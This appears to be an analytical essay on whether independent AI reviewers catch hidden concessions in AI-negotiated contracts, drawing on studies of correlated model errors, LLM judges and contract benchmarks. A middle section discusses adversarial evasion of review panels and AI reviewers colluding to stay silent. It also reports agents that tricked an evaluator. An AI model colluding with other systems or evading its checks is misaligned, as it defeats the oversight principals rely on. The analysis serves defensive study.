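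Question difficulty is unlikely to fully explain shared errors, because some pairs of models share more errors than others. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers between models with the same developer or base architecture. Tieman and Markou compressed models' written answers together to measure how many patterns the answers had in common. Pairs with fewer common patterns tended to make fewer of the same mistakes on unrelated tests, a modest effect that remained after accounting for the models' ability. Difficulty can't easily explain these differences, because a hard question is hard whichever pair is compared. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

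Both causes probably contribute in contract review, in unknown proportions. A principal could get some evidence by giving human experts past drafts with concessions that every model missed. If the experts spot the concessions quickly, the models' training is the more likely cause. If the experts miss them too, the principal would do better to simplify its contracts than to add more reviewers.

Systems can also fail together because of an accident in a particular review. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, distinguish between blind spots that developers share because of a common background and events during a project that affect both developments, such as the use of the same test cases. The remedy for such events is to "decouple" the systems, so that each is exposed to its own independent version of the event. Suppose the delegate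 writes a summary for two reviewers and has a 10% chance of leaving out the annex. If both reviewers rely on that summary, both miss the annex 10% of the time. If they rely on separate summaries, each with an independent 10% chance of omitting it, both miss it only 1% of the time. Salako and Strigini prove that, for two otherwise identical processes, decoupling never makes joint failure more likely on average. It would not help if both reviewers read the annex in full and thought it harmless.

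## The case that review fails once the other side adapts

The calculations so far treat hidden concessions as accidents that each reviewer has some chance of missing. But a counterparty that wants to exploit the principal can deliberately write the kinds of clause that reviewers usually miss, or discard every draft that they would catch. If the systems involved are capable enough, it might even strike a bargain with the reviewers. On this view, a reviewer's good record of catching accidental flaws is weak evidence that it will catch deliberate ones.

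### Choosing the hardest clause

In the earlier example of uneven difficulty, each system misses a hard tenth of the clauses with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.02, and two systems both miss 8.1% of all clauses. That average assumes the counterparty ignores difficulty. A counterparty that knows which clauses are hard will write only those. One system then misses 90% of them, two systems both miss 81% (0.9²), and it takes seven systems to bring the joint miss rate below half.

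A principal who compares reviewers by their average miss rates can choose the wrong one. Suppose one reviewer misses 5% of every kind of clause. Another misses only 1% of most clauses, but 90% of a rare kind that makes up 2% of the total. The second reviewer's average is 2.8%, so it looks nearly twice as good. But if the counterparty knows about the rare kind and uses it for every trap, the second reviewer misses 90% of the traps, while the first still misses 5%.

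Targeting also changes how much it helps to use a different type of system as the reviewer. If the delegate and the reviewer have no hard clauses in common, both miss any given clause at most 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of the time. If half of the delegate's hard clauses are also hard for the reviewer, both miss 4.3% of random clauses. But a counterparty that knows the overlap will write a clause from the shared half, which both systems will miss 81% of the time, the same rate as for two systems of the same type.

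The counterparty may know less than this. If only half of the clauses it picks are hard, two systems of the same type both miss about 41% of its traps. A trap also has to fit the deal and transfer something of value, which rules out many clauses that reviewers would miss.

### Keeping the drafts that pass

A counterparty can also succeed with no idea which clauses are hard. Suppose that a random draft with a trap in it passes the principal's panel of reviewers with probability 2%. If the counterparty produces *n* such drafts and their chances are independent, at least one would pass with probability

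1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a panel of reviewers passes 2% of the drafts it should reject, the chance that at least one gets through is 18% with 10 drafts, just over half with 35 and 87% with 100. A panel that passes only 0.2% lowers the figure for 100 drafts to 18%, but the figure rises to 86% with 1,000 drafts, which an AI system can easily write. The true figures are lower if the drafts resemble one another, as they may, because a reviewer that catches one will then probably catch most of the others.

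Selection also makes a pass less informative. Suppose community A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is attempting a trap, and that honest drafts always pass. If B submits a single untested draft, a pass lowers the probability of a trap to 0.2%. If B could test 100 drafts and submit one that passed, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, argues that training an AI against a detector of bad intentions partly produces better intentions and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. The same can happen to a contract even if no one acts in bad faith. A system that redrafts until its reviewer stops objecting, as *RCBSF* does, removes the flaws the reviewer can see and may leave the others in place.

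*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight team members' views on Yudkowsky's list. One called this an important point to be careful about. Another replied that it is unclear whether such training produces a deceptive model or an aligned one, and a third was unsure how much the problem matters in practice. The second member's doubt applies to negotiation too, because a counterparty whose traps keep failing may decide that an honest draft is less trouble.

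### Making it harder to adapt

Targeting and selection both require the counterparty to predict how the panel will react. The principal can make this harder by using reviewers that the counterparty cannot consult. B might still test its drafts on a public model and hope that A's private panel has the same weaknesses. If each draft has a 2% chance of fooling the public model, the same as for the panel, B has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does among 100 drafts. If the panel's errors are independent of the public model's, that draft still has only a 2% chance of passing the panel, so B succeeds 1.7% of the time. If half the drafts that fool the public model also fool the panel, B succeeds 43% of the time.

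Secrecy therefore gives A little protection if all the available models have similar blind spots. A may gain more by giving its reviewers information that B cannot reproduce in a test, such as A's own research into who controls the technical committee.

Choosing reviewers at random works on the same principle. Suppose A has ten to choose from and B's trap fools six of them. If A draws three at random, the chance that the trap fools all three is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or about 17%. If B knew the three in advance, it could write a trap for those three. Random choice doesn't help against a clause that fools all ten.

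A should also keep B from predicting which drafts will get a thorough review. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a program deters bad behaviour only if the program can't tell a test from the real situation. If A fully reviews only its largest contracts, B can put its traps in the smaller ones.

Limiting redrafts gives B fewer chances to get a trap past A's panel. A trap with a 2% chance of passing each review has a 5.9% chance of getting through in three submissions. But the limit covers only the drafts B shows to the panel, so B can still test others in private. Honest parties also often need many drafts to settle a complicated deal.

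A could instead allow any number of drafts but end the talks when it finds a trap. B then gets only one attempt, with a 2% chance of success. But if the reviewers wrongly report a trap in 5% of honest drafts, a negotiation with ten honest drafts has a 40% chance of ending over a false alarm. A would need a human to confirm each trap, and even then a harmful clause may be an honest mistake.

### When a penalty deters

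Whether B attempts a trap at all depends on what it stands to lose. Let *q* be the probability that the trap gets through, *G* what B gains if it does, and *L* what B loses if A finds it. On average the attempt brings B

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*,

so a penalty deters B if *L* is greater than *G* × *q*/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 2%, a penalty of about a fiftieth of the gain is enough. At 50% the penalty has to match the gain, and at 81% it has to be more than four times as large.

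In the deal over distant resources, the trap would raise B's share from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 points. If B values having no deal as much as a 30% share, it loses 20 points when A ends the talks. The trap is therefore worth attempting only if *q*, the chance that it gets through, is above 57%. At *q* = 2%, B would lose 19.3 points on average by trying. If B has found a clause that two systems both miss 81% of the time, it would gain 8.4 points on average, and deterring B would take a penalty of about 64 points, more than its entire share of the honest deal. Better review makes the penalty much easier to set, since halving *q* to 40.5% reduces the necessary penalty to about 10 points.

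B also has to believe that A will carry out the threat. If A's position without a deal is the same as B's, A also loses 20 points by ending the talks. A would do better to repair the annex and sign, and if B expects that, B loses nothing by trying to get a bad clause through. The problem is worse in Forethought's example of two great powers, where each side values the equal split at 50 times the gamble it would otherwise face, and few principals would give up that much to punish a bad clause.

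A smaller penalty that both sides agree to in advance may be more credible. Each could deposit a sum that it forfeits if an arbitrator finds a deliberate trap in its draft. A can't impose this alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, notes that when AI agents deal across organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover. The remedies then depend more on shared rules and institutions. Damage to reputation can also act as a penalty for a company that negotiates every week, but much less so for a party to a single permanent deal.

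### Reviewers that side with the counterparty

None of these measures works if the reviewers find the trap and keep quiet. Yudkowsky expects very advanced AIs to do this: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs microscopic machines. Humans check the designs with another AI, which secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. It could also hide code in the designs that would create a new superintelligence to divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would recognise this code, but humans would not.

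A similar bargain over a contract requires a reviewer that has aims of its own that the counterparty can serve, expects to gain more from silence than from reporting the trap, and can trust the offer. Yudkowsky accepts that the commitment works only if the checker can verify it, which rules out systems of human-level intelligence. He also thinks humans can't make a competing offer, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

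Duclaux and colleagues study the trust condition with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Here the players are two reviewers that have both noticed a trap, and they can cooperate by staying silent or betray each other by reporting it. Each gets 2 points if both stay silent and 0 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. A reviewer scores one point more by reporting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both report.

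The result can change if the players are programs that read each other's code. A program can be written to stay silent only if it finds a proof that the other will stay silent too. Earlier work proved that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs in which the more successful ones became more common. When the programs had full access to each other's code, every population ended in complete cooperation. Cooperation mostly declined as the programs learned less about one another. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each player can change its behaviour without the other noticing, stable cooperation disappears and both betray. A principal therefore has good reason to tell its reviewers as little as possible about one another.

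These programs are far simpler than language models, yet even their code has proved difficult to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing opponents' code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But understanding a short program is much easier than proving how a large neural network will behave.

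*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* accepts that AIs might learn to trust each other by inspecting code, but argues that they could ally against humans without doing so. Duclaux and colleagues also mention reports of recent incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

Drexler's reply is to use varied reviewers that cannot communicate. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds that a system which answers questions need not be an agent with goals, so an offer of half the universe might not sway a reviewer. Developers can also use a fixed model that judges each draft separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Such a reviewer can't build trust with a partner or punish one that reports a trap.

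Using separate reviewers suits contract review because a single honest reviewer can reveal a trap in the deal. Suppose each of five reviewers has an 80% chance of joining a conspiracy. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 33%. If they are similar enough to reach the same decision by the same reasoning, the chance is 80%, and adding more reviewers doesn't lower it. Drexler's case therefore depends on keeping the reviewers different, while Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate even when they have different goals.

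The DeepMind team found Yudkowsky's claim among the most controversial on the list. One member agreed that very intelligent systems would be unlikely to play any game that humans intend, while another would reject the claim if it applied to debate. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* concludes that four years of progress have fitted the predictions of Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, better than Yudkowsky's. It also criticizes many of Yudkowsky's arguments for relying on vague qualifiers such as "sufficiently powerful". The collusion claim has the same weakness, since a principal cannot tell when its reviewers have become "sufficiently intelligent" to collude. Targeting and selection are the more immediate dangers, because they require only a capable drafter and a good guess about how the reviewers will respond.

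## How often do different systems make the same mistake?

Supporters and critics of separate review disagree about how often a second system catches what the first one missed. Researchers can measure this, but direct measurements on contracts are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from software, exam questions, forecasts and tests in which AI systems judge other systems' work.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

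The best-known experiment dates from 1986 and did not involve AI. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It produced 241 yes-or-no results per test, and it failed the test if it crashed or if any result differed from a trusted reference program's. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify, and all 27 were then run on the same one million tests.

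Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was right on 99.0%. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
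| 8 | 2 |

Three or more programs failed together 704 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect that less than once in a million tests.

Knight and Leveson tested independence with the statistic

z = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *n* is the number of tests, *K* is the number of joint failures and *P* is the probability that at least two programs fail on one test if they fail independently. It gives the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and the result was 100.51.

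The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so a common education does not explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine in California failed on all of those inputs, so using the second to check the first would have gained nothing. A different program could have been a far more useful check, since in 54 of the 90 cross-university pairs where both programs had some failures, the two never failed on the same input.

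About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding rather than the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

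### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose this use of multiple programs, and several former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual, the task small and the testing inadequate. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with stricter procedures, in which the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

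Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. They found no published test of independence for the UCLA programs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

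The point about faults is convincing and also applies to contracts. One reviewer might never open the annex to community A's deal, while another might read it and think it harmless. These mistakes are unrelated, but both reviewers miss the problem and A still loses 15 points.

Redundancy helped in the 1986 experiment. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have reduced it to roughly one in a million, a factor of more than 600.

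### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. These programs had the 429 joint failures mentioned earlier, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently, though 27 of the 48 never failed.

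The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, and the average majority vote among three failed 131 times. That looks like a moderate improvement for everyone, but almost no group of three had a result close to the average. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 produced all the failures, so they averaged

130.99 × 17,296 / 5,452 ≈ 416 failures each.

No group failed more than 419 times. Excluding one very bad program, the faulty programs averaged about 406 failures on their own. So voting removed all the failures in some groups and did nothing useful in nearly all the others.

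A simple explanation that fits the totals is that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. There are 5,406 groups with at least two of those 18, and one other pair of programs that share a fault would account for the remaining 46. The main fault was a geometrical shortcut. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

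Anyone choosing three of these programs should therefore take at most one from the group of 18. Knowing which tool wrote each program would not have helped much, because 55% of pairs of failing programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool. The exception was OpenAI's Codex, whose 11 accepted programs never failed. Ordinary screening would probably not have identified the group either, since 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of including any of the 419 inputs. Identifying the group would have required tests aimed at the difficult geometry.

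These results somewhat understate how well contract review can work, because a vote fails when two of three programs are wrong, while a single correct objection can expose a bad clause. Suppose 18 of 48 reviewers would miss a certain trap. One reviewer chosen at random would miss it 37.5% of the time, but three chosen at random would all miss it only 4.7% of the time.

One radar problem can't show how common such clusters are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On an average problem, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest input the rules allow, the share rose to 72%.

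A vote among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% to 44% of what voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was only 24% to 27%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three programs. However, no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, partly because weaker programs can outvote a correct one.

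Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the layout. Reviewers could have the same weakness. If several of them judge a deal by its headline shares, they may miss different clauses in ordinary drafts, but a counterparty that understands the habit could write one clause that they all miss.

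### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Exam questions allow comparisons among many more models. Kim and colleagues studied over 350, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed 60% of the time. On the other, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions have ten options, and models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of accurate models agreed most on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for a shared developer and, where they knew it, a shared architecture.

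The 60% figure doesn't show what share of the delegate's misses a reviewer will also miss, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models could both be wrong on only 1% of questions and still choose the same wrong answer every time. The figure also describes a choice among wrong answers, whereas a reviewer that misses a clause has failed to flag it, just as the delegate did. One of the measures in Tieman and Markou separates how often both models are wrong from how often they choose the same wrong answer. Its first factor, the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is, is the useful part for contracts. For two independent systems that each miss 20% of concessions, it would be 0.04 / 0.36, or 11%.

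The measure that Goel and colleagues use is easier to apply to missed clauses. It compares two models' agreement with the level that their accuracy alone predicts:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

On Goel and colleagues' measure, 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. For multiple-choice questions, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to every option. When there are only two possible answers and each model picks one, the measure just compares whether each model was right or wrong.

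If a delegate and a reviewer each miss a share *p* of hidden concessions, κ on those concessions is the same as the correlation *ρ* between their errors. We can then calculate

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

P(reviewer misses, given that the delegate missed) = *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the delegate and the reviewer each miss 20% of concessions, and they agree on 84% of concessions instead of the 68% expected from independent systems. Then κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Both systems miss the same 12% of concessions, three times the 4% expected if they were independent, and the reviewer catches only 40% of what the delegate missed.

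Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers, on two sets of questions. They found that mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both results may be right, since weak programmers often make the same elementary mistakes, which strong ones avoid, while an exam question that strong models still get wrong may have one especially plausible wrong answer. It isn't clear which pattern contract review would follow. Even in the code study, the strong models failed together more often than chance predicts.

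### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the grades that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. When both made the same mistake, the wrong answer counted as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. A reviewer much weaker than the delegate could likewise object to sound terms.

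Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which models rated CVs and each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection everywhere, so the gap is not due only to shared errors. But it does show that agreement between models can add little evidence when they rate applicants in similar ways.

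Goel and colleagues gave nine models a more realistic judging task: deciding, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to hard questions were correct. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, while the small model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. For a large Llama model's answers, the same judge's figure was 67%, and the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version.

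This favouritism extended beyond a judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). A principal that chooses a reviewer from a different provider than the delegate's may therefore still get a lenient one. The researchers could not determine whether similarity causes the leniency, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

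### Why forecasting errors look so similar

One of the highest error correlations between models from different providers comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and the paper describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise".

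That conclusion is too strong, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and all three forecast 70%. Each model's error is −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly even though none of them has made a mistake. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a perfect system would always be certain of the answer to a mathematical problem, but real events contain randomness that no forecaster can remove.

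The effect is large enough to produce the whole result. Imagine forecasters whose estimates scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, each independently of the others. The correlation between their errors would be

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.25²) = 0.77.

These imaginary forecasters have the same correlation as the three models, although their personal mistakes have nothing in common.

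The real models did share some mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On the same questions, the Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Chance can therefore explain at most about half of the models' squared error. But Metaculus forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, so part of the gap may come from information the models lacked.

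Comparisons between pairs of models are more useful here, because every pair forecasts the same outcomes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best combination of models on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts were the least correlated with those of the other models, which suggests that differences between providers can matter.

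A hidden concession is already in the draft when the reviewers read it, so no later event pushes their errors in the same direction. The 0.77 figure therefore should not go into the formula for missed clauses. It is more relevant to the predictions a reviewer has to make during the review, such as how much of the total B's committee will exclude.

### The newest models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) provide some of the best figures for recent systems. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the second catches about 40% of the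 first one's errors, compared with 92% if they erred independently.

Five small open-weight models were much less accurate, at 66%, but the correlation among them was only 0.20. It was 0.07 between a small model and a frontier model. A model's company seemed to matter less than its ability. Frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

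A larger panel can still have a serious shared weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independence predicts fewer than one. The title comes from a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give equally precise information:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

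This describes how reliable the average vote is and doesn't predict how often all nine will be wrong. The 5.1% is more informative for a principal who investigates every objection.

The next table applies these correlations to a delegate and a reviewer that each miss 20% of hidden concessions.

| Source of the correlation | *ρ* | Both miss | Delegate's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
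| Independent errors | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| A small and a frontier model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5.1% | 74% |
| Small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 7.2% | 64% |
| Nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 10.2% | 49% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13.0% | 35% |

The second row makes the small models look better than they are, because in practice they would miss far more than 20% if the frontier model missed 20%. The table also shows that we shouldn't compare studies by how many times more often than chance their systems fail together, because that ratio depends on how often each system fails. A correlation of 0.56 gives 3.2 times the independent rate when each system misses 20%, but 7.4 times when each misses 8%. The tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment is partly due to how rarely those programs failed.

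Hossain and colleagues checked whether difficult items explained the frontier models' shared errors. When they adjusted for difficulty, measured by how the small models did, the average correlation barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. On 300 pairs testing safety judgements, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. This rules out items that are hard for weak and strong models alike as the explanation, but some items may be hard only for strong models. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. If 3% were, they would account for more than a third of the apparent errors of a judge marked wrong 8% of the time, and every good judge would share those errors. Random changes to the reference answers had little effect on the correlation among the small models, but they would matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

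Training on preferences is another suspected cause of shared errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on preference data, and the correlation fell slightly, by 0.02. The training was too short for this to be strong evidence.

### Searching for flaws that nobody has pointed out

A contract reviewer has to search for mistakes, unlike a judge that compares two answers and knows where to look. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to contract review. They took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Ten recent models then searched the old code without knowing where the bugs were. The best model found 20.8% of them.

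The model GPT-5.6 Luna searched all the projects nine times. Another model found a bug only 5% of the time when Luna missed it in all nine searches, compared with 87% of the time when Luna found it in all nine. If the models had found bugs at random within each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. So a second model was less than half as likely as chance would predict to find a bug that Luna consistently missed.

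Repeating the search with one model also had limited value. A single run of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the bugs, and five runs together found 26.7%. Five independent searches with the same success rate would have found 58%.

The systems also tended to overlook the same kinds of bug. They reported many local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, and relatively few omissions. For example, missing code for an input the program was supposed to handle made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes but only 8% of the models' findings. That is a bad sign for deals where the harm comes from a missing term. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, though, because maintainers may learn about an omission when the software fails in use, whereas the models mainly read the code. Some of these bugs may be hard for anyone to find by reading.

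In a much smaller test, reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four AI reviewers checked code that broke the medical record-keeping rule that an injury's external cause can't be coded as the principal diagnosis. Each reviewer made five attempts, and none reported the violation. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, 20 failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time. Two of the reviewers used Anthropic models, so the panel was less varied than it looked. A likely explanation is that none of the reviewers knew the rule or thought to apply it, in which case the remedy would be to give them the rule.

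### An experiment on contracts

The most useful studies for a principal record which systems found each flaw, as the software experiments do. Correlations between AI judges' errors are less direct evidence, because they mix missed flaws with false alarms. Two reviewers that both object to harmless clauses will have correlated errors even if they rarely miss the same trap. The software experiments are limited in a different way, because most of the programs failed less than once in a thousand tests and nobody designed their faults to escape detection.

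In a direct experiment, lawyers would write two versions of each of several hundred realistic agreements, one sound and one with a hidden concession. The concessions would include a definition that interacts with a distant clause, a missing protection, and a side agreement that changes the main text. Systems from every major provider would then review all the drafts several times, with identical instructions and background documents. A system would count as catching a concession only if it named the harmful terms and explained the loss. The sound versions would show how many false alarms each system raises.

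The main result would be the share of one system's misses that another system catches. If the delegate missed 20% of 500 traps, those 100 misses would be enough to estimate another system's catch rate on them to within about 10 percentage points. If reviewers from other providers catch 80% of all traps and nearly 80% of those 100, their errors are close to independent of the delegate's, and the case for separate review is strong. If they catch only about as many of the 100 as a second run of the delegate's own model does, changing providers has added nothing.

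Human experts should review the same drafts. Most existing studies lack a measure of difficulty that does not depend on language models. The experts' results would provide one, which would help distinguish blind spots that AI systems share from traps that are hard for anyone.

In the last stage, an adversarial drafting system would rewrite each trap until one publicly available model no longer detected it. The other reviewers would then read the rewritten versions. The share of traps they also missed would replace the one-half assumed in the earlier calculation of B's chances against a private panel.

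## Can a reviewer find a concession that someone has hidden?

A reviewer can prove that the 35/65 deal is unfair by pointing to three provisions and doing one sum, but it first has to find those provisions in a long draft, which is much harder than checking a flaw somebody has already located. Tests suggest that current AI systems miss many problems in contracts, and theory suggests that there may be some traps no reviewer can find.

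### What current systems find

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) trained a small open model on Japanese law and includes one of the newest tests. In it, a model is given a scenario and one clause proposed by the counterparty, and must list the risks for the client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Each answer is compared with three to six points from the official commentary on the contract. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points. The specialised model covered about half as many, and it did worst on clauses that someone had tilted against the client.

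Opus also graded the answers, including its own, so its score may be too high, though some of the points it missed may have been minor. The task was easier than real review in one important way, because the model read only one clause and knew it came from the other side.

Tests on scientific papers show a similar weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared twelve models' criticisms of papers in Nature-family journals with those of expert scientists. Two Claude Opus models raised 38% to 39% of the experts' points, GPT-5.4 raised 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised 14%. Most of the criticisms the models made were valid. GPT-5.4's were valid 94% of the time, compared with 89% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 raised more of the experts' points (32%). A principal that upgrades its reviewer could therefore get more reliable objections but miss more concessions.

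*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 whole commercial contracts, asking about 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and licences. The models had to quote the relevant wording or answer that there was none. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did best, with F1 scores of about 0.64. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of relevant clauses that the model finds. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 had a recall of about 69% and a precision of about 60%.

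The misses were mostly partial. GPT-4.1 failed on about 31% of the clauses that were present. It wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7%, and for the other 24% it quoted something but left out part of the relevant wording. That could be serious in a negotiation, since the missing part may be an exception that changes what the clause does. All the models date from around mid-2025, and they did worse on rare and long clauses. The task also only tested whether models could locate clauses, so a model could quote the leftovers clause in community A's deal perfectly without noticing that it harms A.

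### A reviewer that flags nearly everything

A high detection rate can be worthless if the reviewer also objects to sound contracts. The clearest example comes from *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI model to plant about 24,000 flaws in American contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. The flaws were ambiguous wording, omissions, misused terms, broken structure and direct inconsistencies. Each could conflict either with another part of the contract or with the law, making ten kinds in all.

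The benchmark has three tasks. In the simplest, the model determines whether a document contains any discrepancy. In another, it classifies the document as having an internal discrepancy, a conflict with the law or no discrepancy. In the hardest, it must find the passage with the discrepancy, explain the problem and cite any law that the passage contradicts.

On the yes-or-no task, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected about 92% of the altered contracts in one of the two collections, but its accuracy was only 48%. If it read 100 altered contracts and 100 originals, it would have answered 96 of the 200 correctly. The altered contracts would account for 92 of those, so it would have passed only 4 originals and flagged the other 96. Its precision would then be 92/188, or 49%, which matches the published figure.

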